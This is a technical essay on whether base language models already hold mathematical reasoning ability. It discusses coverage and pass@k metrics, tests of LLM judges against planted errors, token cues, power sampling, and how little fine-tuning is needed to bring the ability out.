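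### Why loss can be a poor guide to coverage

Developers usually track pretraining with cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the text. Apart from a constant that depends only on the data, this loss equals the average of log(P_data / P_model), or the KL divergence. The coverage profile measures how often the same ratio is very large, which the average does not always show.

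Suppose there are 100 problems, each with one correct solution that the data distribution always produces. Model A gives every solution a probability of 50%. Model B gives 90 of the solutions a probability of nearly 100% and the other ten 0.1% each. Both models have an average loss of about 0.69 per solution. With one attempt per problem, A solves about 50 problems and B solves about 90. With 100 attempts per problem, A solves essentially all of them, while B solves about 91.

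The loss does put a limit on how bad coverage can be. Chen and colleagues show that

Cov(N) ≤ KL / (log N − 1)

for N above e (about 2.7), where KL is measured over the whole response. For long solutions, this limit is nearly useless. Suppose a model loses just 0.01 per token relative to the data distribution, over a solution of 1,000 tokens. The KL divergence is then 10, and guaranteeing that no more than a tenth of the data's responses are missed would take about 10^43 attempts or more.

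Coverage can be much better than the KL divergence suggests. Chen and colleagues trained models on a synthetic graph-reasoning task and found that the final KL divergence grew in proportion to problem length, but the coverage profile did not. During training, the KL divergence kept improving even when coverage got worse. Coverage predicted pass@N better than KL divergence for large N and about equally well for small N.

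In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported a pretraining loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for the company's recent models. These losses are averages over OpenAI's own code and don't show how much probability a model gives to correct solutions in mathematics.

### Why next-token training helps coverage

This is partly because responses that hardly matter can make the loss very high. Suppose one solution in 1,000 uses a certain method and a model trains on 500 solutions. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 uses the method. If none does, a model that copies the frequencies it has seen would give the method a probability of zero, making its KL divergence infinite even though it misses only 0.1% of the data distribution.

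Next-token training also strongly penalises a model for giving too little probability to responses in its training data. If the model makes a training example N times less likely than the data distribution does, its loss on that example is higher by log N. A model that does this on many examples will therefore fit the training data worse than one that covers them. Chen and colleagues use this to bound Cov(N) for the model that best fits the training data. The bound shrinks as the number of training examples grows, and part of it also shrinks as N grows. Unlike the usual bounds on KL divergence, it doesn't explicitly depend on the length of the responses. In this sense, coverage can improve with less data than the loss would suggest.

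The theorem assumes that some model of the chosen type matches the data distribution exactly, and that training finds the best fit. Real training uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each batch of examples. For a simplified linear model, Chen and colleagues show that this method can bring back the dependence on length, and that rescaling the updates removes it. The theory gives a good reason to expect better coverage than the loss implies, but researchers can't use it to calculate a real model's coverage of AIME problems, because the coverage profile depends on the exact probabilities of the data distribution, which are unknown for web text. In practice, they estimate coverage by sampling solutions and computing pass@k.

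### Stating a budget

Every text has a nonzero probability when sampling from a model's full distribution, so a claim that the model does or doesn't "contain" a solution needs a stated number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, 256 attempts will all fail about 8% of the time.

The sampling settings also matter. The 95% cutoff that Wang, Dravid and colleagues used excludes some tokens, and a solution that requires an excluded token cannot appear, however many times the program tries.

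The limit on reply length also affects pass@k, and can matter more than any other setting. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested two post-trained Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on AIME 2026. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens per reply, pass@64 was 40.0%, and most replies reached the limit before giving an answer. With a limit of about 65,000 tokens, pass@64 was 96.7%. These were not base models, but a short limit can lower the score of any model that writes long solutions.

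### Lucky guesses

More attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right answer without solving the problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random has p = 0.001 on every problem. Its expected score is 6% at k = 64, 23% at k = 256 and 64% at k = 1,024, or about 19 of the 30 problems.

Real models may do better than uniform guessing by favouring plausible numbers, or worse by repeating the same wrong answer. When a model succeeds only once in 1,024 attempts, we can't tell from pass@k alone whether that success was a sound solution or a lucky guess.

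*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) limits k, the number of attempts per problem, to 32 because a random guesser would score only about 3% on AIME with that many attempts. However, a low limit also misses ability that is real but rare. A model with a 1 in 500 chance of producing a sound solution on each attempt has only about a 6% chance of producing one in 32 attempts.

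### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes another remedy, a measure called CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought. It uses the same estimator as pass@k, but c counts only replies in which both the final answer and the reasoning are correct, which excludes lucky answers.

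One of the paper's examples is a problem from AIME 2024 about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, which would have given 960. It then put a corner at the wrong distance from the centre, which happened to halve the result to 480, the correct answer. Ordinary pass@k counts this as a success. The model may also have seen the published answer in training, since only AIME 2025 clearly came after its training data.

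Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one as k grew, and sometimes overtook it. When answers also had to pass the reasoning check, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024, with a larger gap on AIME 2025. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500, where the base model already solved most problems in a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems.

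They also explain how rewarding only the final answer could improve reasoning. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, sound reasoning gives a correct answer 90% of the time, unsound reasoning does so 10% of the time, and a fifth of the model's replies are sound. The average reward is 0.26. Sound replies average 0.64 above that and unsound ones 0.16 below, so training favours sound reasoning overall, though it can still reinforce an unsound reply that happens to reach the correct answer. After 180 steps of their own training run, a substantial share of the correct answers to easy training questions still had flawed reasoning, according to their judge.

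### Can an automatic judge do the checking?

The judge was a language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, because reading so many solutions by hand would have been far too expensive. It assessed each solution three times. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts on difficult problems themselves and found it fairly reliable, though they acknowledged that it makes mistakes.

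Taşaltı and colleagues tested Wen and colleagues' judge by planting errors in solutions. They made four altered copies of each of 720 solutions with correct answers, then gave all the versions to that judge and two larger models, DeepSeek's V4-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The table shows how often each judge approved a solution in most of its verdicts.

| Version of the solution | Wen and colleagues' judge | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 |
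|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| One number changed mid-solution | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 87% | 85% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 71% | 18% | 34% |
| Correct answer replaced throughout with the same wrong number | 62% | 25% | 54% |

All three judges approved solutions with a wrong number in the middle about as often as unedited ones. The two larger judges approved solutions with a wrong final answer less often, but this drop was smaller when the same wrong number appeared throughout the solution. Their verdicts seem to have depended more on whether the reasoning agreed with the answer than on whether the solution was right. Wen and colleagues' own judge also approved most of the wrong answers.

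Asking a judge for several verdicts doesn't solve this. Wen and colleagues argued that requiring three approvals makes false approvals much rarer, but that holds only if the judge's mistakes are independent, and a judge may repeat the same mistake all three times. Even when Taşaltı and colleagues required all three verdicts to be positive, no judge was noticeably stricter with the solution containing the changed number than with the unedited one.

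*LogicGraph* (2026), a study of formal logic problems, reports a similar example. A model drew a conclusion from two facts without citing the rule that connects them. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it, apparently because they filled in the missing rule themselves.

The planted errors were mild, which favours Wen and colleagues. Changing one number may leave the rest of the argument intact, and Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether each change affected later steps. The judge did catch a much bigger error, mistaking a rhombus for a square. The judges' verdicts also clearly reflect something in the solutions of older models. For Qwen2.5 models, requiring a judge to approve the reasoning lowered pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points across four sets of competition problems, and four different judges gave nearly the same average. For the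 newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, the drop was only 4.1 points.

It's unclear whether the judges rejected solutions for mistakes or for missing steps, because they were told to look for both. They may have rejected short but valid solutions from a base model and approved longer ones from a trained model, which would exaggerate the gap that Wen and colleagues found. Overlooking more real errors in the trained model's polished solutions would also exaggerate the gap, while overlooking more of the base model's errors would hide part of it. So I think their result is good evidence that some of a base model's successes at large k are lucky, but weaker evidence of how many.

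The judge's error rate matters more as k grows, because a single wrongly approved reply counts a problem as solved. A judge that rejected 90% of lucky answers would cut the random guesser's AIME score at k = 1,024 from 64% to about 10%, but rejecting only half would cut it to 40%. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes such a judge first publish how it responds to planted errors, and report the checked score next to ordinary pass@k at more than one length limit.

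## Getting better answers without changing the weights

Researchers can make a base model's first attempt more likely to succeed, without any training, by changing the prompt, writing the first tokens of the reply themselves, or sampling tokens differently. The weights stay the same, so a gain is good evidence that the model already had most of what it needed. Worked examples in the prompt are a partial exception because they can show the model a technique it lacked.

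### Prompts and worked examples

Wang and colleagues trace this line of work to two papers from 2022. Wei and colleagues showed that demonstrations with step-by-step solutions encourage a model to write out intermediate steps, and Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect from the instruction "Let's think step by step". In 2024, Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou used neither demonstrations nor that instruction. Greedy decoding starts with only the most probable first token, so they tried alternative first tokens for each problem and found reasoning that greedy decoding had missed.

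Demonstrations work because a base model continues whatever text it is given. After five problems with long, careful solutions, another long, careful solution is a likely continuation. In November 2026, Yandex's developers reported in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* that the quality and length of the demonstrations could change a base model's score substantially. On MATH-500, longer reasoning in the demonstrations generally raised scores, though not equally for every model. The developers chose demonstrations that worked well for several models. With these, their own model scored 91.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored 80.7%.

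On harder problems, the Yandex researchers dropped the demonstrations, because examples can also limit how long a model reasons. Without demonstrations, their model solved 96.7% of the AIME 2026 problems at least once in 32 attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base stayed close to zero on the hard tests in every setting they tried. The harder problems must explain part of its drop, but a model that scores 80.7% on MATH-500 presumably knows enough mathematics to solve some of them. Yandex's model had also gone through a final training stage of 280 billion tokens focused on reasoning and tool use, so it probably needed less prompting.

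Short examples can lower a model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues gave several base models four worked examples, and the one they print is only a few sentences long. With the examples, SmolLM3-3B rose from 20.9% to 38.0% on MATH-500, but Qwen3-14B fell from 72.2% to 52.3%. This fits Yandex's finding about length, although only the prompt without examples asked for step-by-step reasoning.

### Fixing the first two tokens

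An even smaller change is to write only the start of the reply. For a prompt x, an opening c and a continuation y, the probability of the whole reply is

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

The probability that a model writes a particular response is the chance that it writes the opening multiplied by the chance that it then continues in that particular way. A model may reason well after a certain opening but seldom write that opening. With prefilling, a program supplies the opening and the model writes the rest, so only the second factor matters.

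The accuracy of Olmo-3-7B's unaided replies to MATH-500 depended heavily on how they began. About 29% began by finishing the prompt's last sentence with a period and leaving a blank line, and 71.6% of those were correct. Another 56% began with a period and a single line break, and only 24.8% of those were correct. The remaining 15% had an accuracy of 45.6%. Overall accuracy was 41.5%.

On the 340 problems where the model used both kinds of opening, replies that began with a blank line were correct 47 percentage points more often than the others. This suggests that their higher accuracy isn't simply due to the model leaving a blank line more often on easy problems.

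Wang and colleagues search for a good opening, or token cue, without an answer key:

1. They collect the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model is most likely to write, averaged over 30 training problems.
2. For each opening, they sample 16 continuations per problem and extract the final answers.
3. They discard openings that leave many more replies without an answer.
4. They choose the opening whose answers agree most, as measured by entropy.

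Entropy is 0 bits if all 16 answers are the same and 1 bit if they split evenly between two. For Olmo-3-7B, average entropy was 1.46 bits without a cue and 0.44 bits with the chosen cue, which was a period, a blank line and "Okay". That cue scored within 1.1 points of the best of 500 openings on MATH-500, so agreement was a good guide to accuracy here. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since a model can repeat the same mistake 16 times.

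The table gives pass@1 for two base models, with and without their cues, and for versions trained with reinforcement learning. The cue for Qwen3-14B was "Alright" followed by a comma.

| Model and benchmark | No cue | With cue | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
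| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% |

On MATH-500, a two-token cue improved results about as much as reinforcement learning did. On AIME 2024, Olmo's cue recovered only about half of the gain from reinforcement learning, so the MATH-500 result doesn't hold on harder problems for every model.

The cue mostly made Olmo more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Its pass@16 on MATH-500 was 94.0% without the cue and 95.4% with it. For Qwen3-14B on AIME 2024, however, pass@16 rose much more, from 37.9% to 61.5%. A bad opening can evidently prevent a model from finding a correct solution even in 16 attempts.

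Cued replies averaged 6,700 tokens, compared with 4,800 for uncued ones, but length alone doesn't explain the gain. Some other openings produced replies about twice as long as the cued ones and still scored below the uncued model. A blank line followed by a random token scored between 33% and 47%. An automatic prompt optimiser that did have the answer key produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which scored 67.0%, lower than "Okay".

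The word's position also mattered. When the researchers inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph, Olmo scored around 70%. Inserting it at the start of any paragraph from the third to the sixth gave 23% to 30%, below the 38% Olmo scored without it.

The method doesn't work for every model. Without examples in the prompt, none of the openings the researchers tried raised Llama-3.1-8B's score much above zero, and with four examples, the openings lowered its score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which writes out solutions without help, gained only two or three points.

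### How "Chicken" became a cue

Most of the reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data open with "Okay", which suggests that the cue comes from that data but doesn't prove it. Wang and colleagues tested this by editing the data and repeating part of the training. Each run started from Olmo-3-7B's last pretraining checkpoint and used 10 billion tokens, with the same document order, settings and random seed.

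The control run used the original text. The "rename" run replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. The "redirect" run made the same replacement and also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers. The table shows MATH-500 scores when each opening word follows a blank line.

| Opening | Control | Rename | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
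| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

On one factorisation problem, the control model continued from "Chicken" by inventing a puzzle about chicken nuggets. The rename model continued "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. The redirect model, given "Okay", wrote a short question and answered that instead. The scores are low because the runs were short. A model trained on a renamed version of the full 100 billion tokens scored 76.9% when given "Chicken", compared with 18.2% for a model trained on the unedited text.

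This is strong evidence that training data can make a word work as a cue or stop it from working, whatever the word means. SmolLM3-3B showed the same pattern. When reasoning traces made up 10% of its training tokens, renaming raised the score with "Chicken" from 1.4% to 25.8%, the same level as "Okay". When traces made up 0.55%, the model's published share, the score with "Chicken" reached only 11.7%.

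But the traces in mid-training can't fully explain why the cues work. "Okay" still worked in the rename run, where the researchers had removed it from the text, probably because it already helped at the end of pretraining. "Hmm" opens only 13 of 148,607 traces, yet it scored 30.4% in the control run, nearly as much as "Okay". The rise in scores without a cue is also unexplained. The edited models were more likely to open with "To" than with "Answer", which may have helped.

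All three versions of the data kept the reasoning traces, apart from the edited words, so the experiment shows how a word comes to trigger reasoning, but not whether the model could have reasoned just as well without the traces.

The researchers also applied the idea to the instruction from 2022 by replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the training text. They then put one phrase or the other in the prompt. The edit raised the score for "Think duck duck goose" from 6.4% to 16.5%, while the score for "Think step by step" went from 12.2% to 14.9%. So a model can respond to such an instruction because of the text that usually follows it, even if the words don't describe a way of reasoning.

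### Power sampling

Cues change where a reply starts. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, instead changed how the program chooses among complete replies. If p(x) is the probability that the base model gives to a whole reply x, their method, power sampling, aims to draw each reply with a probability proportional to

p(x)^α

where α is greater than 1. They mostly used α = 4, which turns a reply that is twice as probable as another into one that is 16 times as probable. The idea is that if reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, a program should be able to sharpen it directly.

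Sharpening shifts probability toward a model's most likely replies, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a model can give only three replies to a problem, the correct one with probability 0.4 and two wrong ones with 0.3 each. Raising these to the fourth power gives 0.0256, 0.0081 and 0.0081, and rescaling them to sum to 1 lifts the correct reply's probability to about 61%. If the correct reply instead starts at 0.1 and the wrong ones at 0.45 each, its probability falls to about 0.1%.

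The method also sharpens the distribution over whole texts rather than over answers, so it can make a correct answer less likely when its probability is spread over many different solutions. Suppose the 0.4 in the first example is split among four correct replies with 0.1 each. At α = 4 the four replies together get only about 2.4%, although the answer they share is still the most probable one under the original model.

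Sampling at a temperature of 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but it does this separately for each token, without accounting for what can follow. Karan and Du illustrate the difference with two-token texts, and the first example above can be adapted in the same way. Suppose the correct reply starts with the token A, and both wrong replies start with B and differ only in their second token. The first token is then A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, because B's probability is the sum of those of the two wrong replies. A temperature of 1/4 favors the more likely first token, so the chance of A falls to about 16%. Power sampling instead applies the exponent to the probabilities of the three complete replies, which gives the correct one a 61% chance.

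To sample from p(x)^α directly, a program would have to add up p(x)^α over every possible reply, which is impossible in practice. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two replies:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/α.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, keeps everything before it and has the model rewrite the rest.
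3. It replaces the old text x with the new text x′ with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]), where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. Otherwise it keeps the old text.
4. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block and the process repeats.

The q terms correct for the model proposing some texts more often than others. In the simplest version, every proposal is a completely new reply sampled at temperature 1. The program then always accepts a switch from a reply with probability 0.3 to one with probability 0.4, and accepts the reverse switch 42% of the time. After enough steps, it holds the more probable reply 61% of the time, as intended. With too few steps, the result still depends on the first draft.

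On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% with a lower temperature, and 74.8% with power sampling. Lowering the temperature therefore achieved more than three-quarters of power sampling's gain. After reinforcement learning on MATH problems, the same model scored 78.5%. Over several attempts per problem, power sampling did better than the trained model, whose replies varied less.

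Karan and Du limited replies to 3,072 tokens. They estimate that the method generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for replies averaging 679 tokens. If the block size is fixed, the total number of tokens generated grows with the square of the reply's length.

### The same methods on AIME

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested both power sampling and an opening word on harder problems. They used Karan and Du's settings of α = 4, 16 blocks and ten attempts per block, but allowed replies of up to 8,192 tokens. They ran ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6. The table shows pass@1.

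| Model and contest | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling helped in only one of the four cases, and in that case it only matched greedy decoding. The greedy scores are rough because they come from a single run on 30 problems. But the trained models scored about 6 to 14 points higher than power sampling in every case.

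Even on MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy only from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained model reached 84.4%. Over eight runs, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, while ordinary sampling solved 408. Here too, the method mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

On the 120 problems of AIME 2022 to 2025, the base model Qwen3-4B scored 10.0% on its own, 13.2% when its reply had to begin with "Alright", and 19.3% after reinforcement learning. That one word recovered about 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The figure is imprecise, because the base model's score varied by about two points between runs, and extending the opening to "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%. Letting the trained model pick about 4% of the tokens throughout the reply recovered 90.5% of the gain, so most of it came from choices after the first word.

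Inserting other typical words by rule lowered the score. It fell to 4.5% when the program forced "Wait" at points where the trained model seemed likely to use it. A word that often accompanies good reasoning doesn't help everywhere in a reply, as with a late "Okay" in Olmo's replies.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement about power sampling comes from the baseline. In a follow-up to Karan and Du's paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) also tested Qwen3-8B. They got 79.5% on MATH-500 with Karan and Du's method, close to the 78.5% that Zhang and colleagues got. But for ordinary sampling, Zhou and colleagues used the model's unmodified probabilities and got 58.5%, while Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and got 76.0%. The gain is therefore 21 points in one paper and 2.5 in the other, mainly because a temperature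 of 0.6 already sharpens the model's probabilities.

The gain from power sampling also depends on the model. Karan and Du found that power sampling scored about 6 to 8 points higher than low-temperature sampling on MATH-500 with two Qwen2.5 models. Zhou and colleagues found a gain of about 5 points with the same two models, but only 2 with Qwen3-8B.

Difficulty is the most natural explanation for the failure on AIME, but it can't be the whole explanation. If a model usually gets a problem wrong, its most probable replies may well be wrong too, as in the second toy example. But a model with a low average score can still give the correct reply the highest probability on a few problems. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-8B scored only 3.2% with ordinary sampling, and Zhou and colleagues raised this to 6.4% with a low temperature and 9.5% with power sampling. The gain from 6.4% to 9.5% is about one problem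 out of 30, so it is weak evidence that power sampling has a general advantage on hard contests.

Longer replies also make sampling harder. An early decision, such as which method to try, may determine whether the solution succeeds, but a random cut in a long text will usually fall after it. If the decision comes within the first 50 tokens of a 5,000-token reply, a single cut has only a 1% chance of falling early enough to change it. Zhang and colleagues raised the length limit but kept the number of blocks and attempts the same, so their program had fewer attempts per token to find a better approach.

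Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this by cutting where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps. In a simplified model of reasoning, they proved that the number of steps this sampler needs depends on how many real decisions a reply contains, while the number needed with random cuts can grow with the reply's length. On AIME 2026, the change raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 9.5% to 13.1%, but Qwen3-8B only from 9.5% to 10.3%. Slow sampling therefore seems to be a real problem for some models.

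Part of the problem may be the distribution that power sampling targets. In Zhang and colleagues' AIME runs, power sampling raised the share of replies that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Once a model starts repeating itself, each further repetition is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable text may favour loops. If so, sampling from that distribution more accurately would not help, because it would produce loops more reliably.

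Researchers also dispute whether the extra computation is worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 critique that found that drawing several replies and keeping the best one recovers most of power sampling's gains. Zhou and colleagues compared their improved sampler with a similar method, which keeps the reply with the highest average log-probability. At roughly equal numbers of tokens, their sampler did better in all six tests when the replies came from ordinary sampling, and in five when they came from low-temperature sampling.

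The difference in opening words is easier to reconcile. Wang and colleagues searched for the best cue for each model and prompt, and for the smaller Qwen3-4B, the search picked "To determine" under one prompt. Zhang and colleagues chose "Alright" because their trained model tended to use it, and their prompt was different, so a search might have found a better opening for their setting. But their prompt used a chat format, and the base model sometimes continued the prompt instead of answering. Some of the 35% may come from preventing that.

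The share of the gain recovered also depends on how much training improved the model. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B for 300 steps on MATH problems, with replies limited to 4,096 tokens, and the base model given only its cue scored higher on AIME 2024 than the trained model. Olmo with its cue scored well below the model that the Allen Institute had trained and released. The same two tokens could therefore produce all of the gain from a short training run but a much smaller part of the gain from a longer or better one.

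## How little training brings out an ability

Unlike token cues and sampling methods, training changes the weights, so a higher score afterwards could mean that the model learned something new. One test is how much information the training supplied. If very little information raises the score a lot, most of the ability was probably already there, because the update was too small to contain it. A 26-byte update, for example, cannot hold the rules of arithmetic, let alone a method for solving word problems.

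This inference depends on how researchers measure information. They have counted training examples, trained parameters and bits, and the three counts can give very different impressions of the same training run.

### A few hundred worked solutions

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 problems with long worked solutions. Its pass@1 rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 79.4% to 94.8%. On AIME 2025, which took place after the model's first release, it scored 44.6%, according to the project's own page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025). Ye and colleagues extend LIMA's hypothesis from chat to reasoning, arguing that a model with enough mathematics from pretraining needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it.

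*s1* (2025) trained the same model on 1,000 solutions written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The result, s1-32B, scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 93.0% on MATH-500. Yang, who cites s1-32B as evidence for the importance of pretraining, reports that the starting model did not catch up with it even when given up to 64 tries per problem and scored on its most common answer. The starting model may still have solved some of the problems it was marked wrong on, since a correct answer can appear among 64 replies without being the most common one.

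Using more examples did not help when they were worse. Ye and colleagues trained the same starting model on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection, and its average over ten benchmarks fell from 49.9% to 32.3%. Training on 114,000 examples from OpenThoughts, whose solutions come from DeepSeek-R1, raised the average to 58.3%, while training on the 817 LIMO examples raised it to 72.8%. They also took 500 of the LIMO problems and varied only the solutions. The model trained on the solutions they rated worst scored about 15 points lower on AIME 2024 than the model trained on those they rated best.

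If the choice of examples matters this much, the choice itself carries information. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems. They discarded those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only problems that DeepSeek-R1 and other strong models often failed. They collected solutions from human experts and several models, including R1, and studied the correct ones to decide what makes a good solution.

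A set of 817 examples can hold a substantial amount of information, even if training on it takes little work. Specifying which 817 problems were chosen, even from a pool of 10 million, takes only about 12,000 bits, but the solutions contain far more. If each solution is 5,000 tokens long and each token carries half a bit that the model could not already predict, the set supplies about 2 million bits. Much of that is wording, but the rest could easily include strategies that R1 acquired through large-scale reinforcement learning.

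The 817 training examples can't cover all the mathematics that AIME requires. To compare starting models, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same examples. This older model has the same architecture and size but saw less mathematics and code in pretraining, and it reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH-500. The two models also went through different post-training, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. But the training clearly depended on something that the newer model had and the older one lacked.

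### Reinforcement learning on one problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) used RLVR to train the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single problem, which raised its average score across several benchmarks by 17.8 points. Training on four problems worked as well as training on the full set of about 1,200.

Other models gained less. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was unstable during training, though training on one or a few problems still worked about as well as training on the full set. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained 6.9 points from one problem, 9.4 from four, and more from the full set.

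Training on one problem can hardly teach the techniques needed for hundreds of different ones, so this is better evidence of elicitation than LIMO. But it can supply more than a few bits of information, because RLVR grades new attempts at every update. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the grades carry at most about 13 bits. A thousand such updates would supply up to 13,000 bits, although the amount per update shrinks as the model comes to solve the problem every time. This feedback can strengthen a habit that appears in some attempts, such as writing out each step, but it can't supply a theorem that none of them uses.

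### Thirteen parameters

Counting the trained parameters gives a firmer limit on how much information training can add, because a stored number can't hold more bits than its format allows. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, trained small random selections of a model's parameters and measured how much of the gain from full fine-tuning they recovered. For example, if a model scores 40% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, a score of 60% recovers half the gain. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

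Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, combined tiny updates with reinforcement learning. They started from LoRA, a common method that freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it. For an 8-billion-parameter model, even the smallest ordinary LoRA has about 3 million trainable numbers. Their version, TinyLoRA, replaces W with

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

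where U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W itself and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and all the layers can share them. In effect, training recombines directions that the network already uses.

Thirteen such numbers at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Their usable capacity may be smaller. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that full fine-tuning stores about 3.95 bits per parameter, and at that rate 13 parameters would hold about 51 bits.

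Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters. The size of the improvement is unclear because Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in one place in their paper and 88.2% in another. The results on harder problems are more informative. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks, including MATH-500 and AIME 2024, after reinforcement learning. The scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier paper whose training set-up Morris and colleagues followed.

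| Parameters trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 13 | 50.1% | – |
| 196 | 53.2% | 43.7% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| All (7.6 billion) | 55.2% | 59.5% |

Training 13 parameters of the instruction-trained model recovered about two-thirds of the gain, and training 196 recovered 87%. With 196 parameters, the base model recovered 29%, and its score on MATH-500 fell slightly. It may have needed a larger update because instruction training had already taught the other model some of what it needed, such as how to lay out an answer. The base model also had more to gain.

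The training method also made a large difference. When Morris and colleagues trained 120 parameters with reinforcement learning, the model scored 95% on GSM8K. When they used demonstrations, it scored only 84% with 120 parameters and 83% with 13. They argue that demonstration training rewards the model for predicting every token, including choices of wording that don't affect whether the answer is right, and that learning these uses up the available capacity. So if an ability seems to need a large update, that is weak evidence that the model lacked it, because a different training method might have brought it out with a much smaller update.

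As with token cues, the share of the gain recovered depends on how much the full training run improved the model. If training a few thousand parameters recovers 95% of the gain from a short run, we can't infer from that what the model could learn in a longer one.

### Larger models need less

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of three sizes on as few as 29 solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The 32-billion-parameter model improved substantially. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models improved slightly or got worse, even though they became better at predicting solutions they had not trained on. The 32-billion-parameter model's greater capacity to store new information can't fully explain the difference, because it also improved substantially when training changed only a small LoRA with 0.03% as many parameters as the full model.

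Morris and colleagues also found that, with reinforcement learning, larger models in the Qwen2.5 family needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best performance. Training 13 parameters recovered two-thirds of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while training 16 recovered only 29% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

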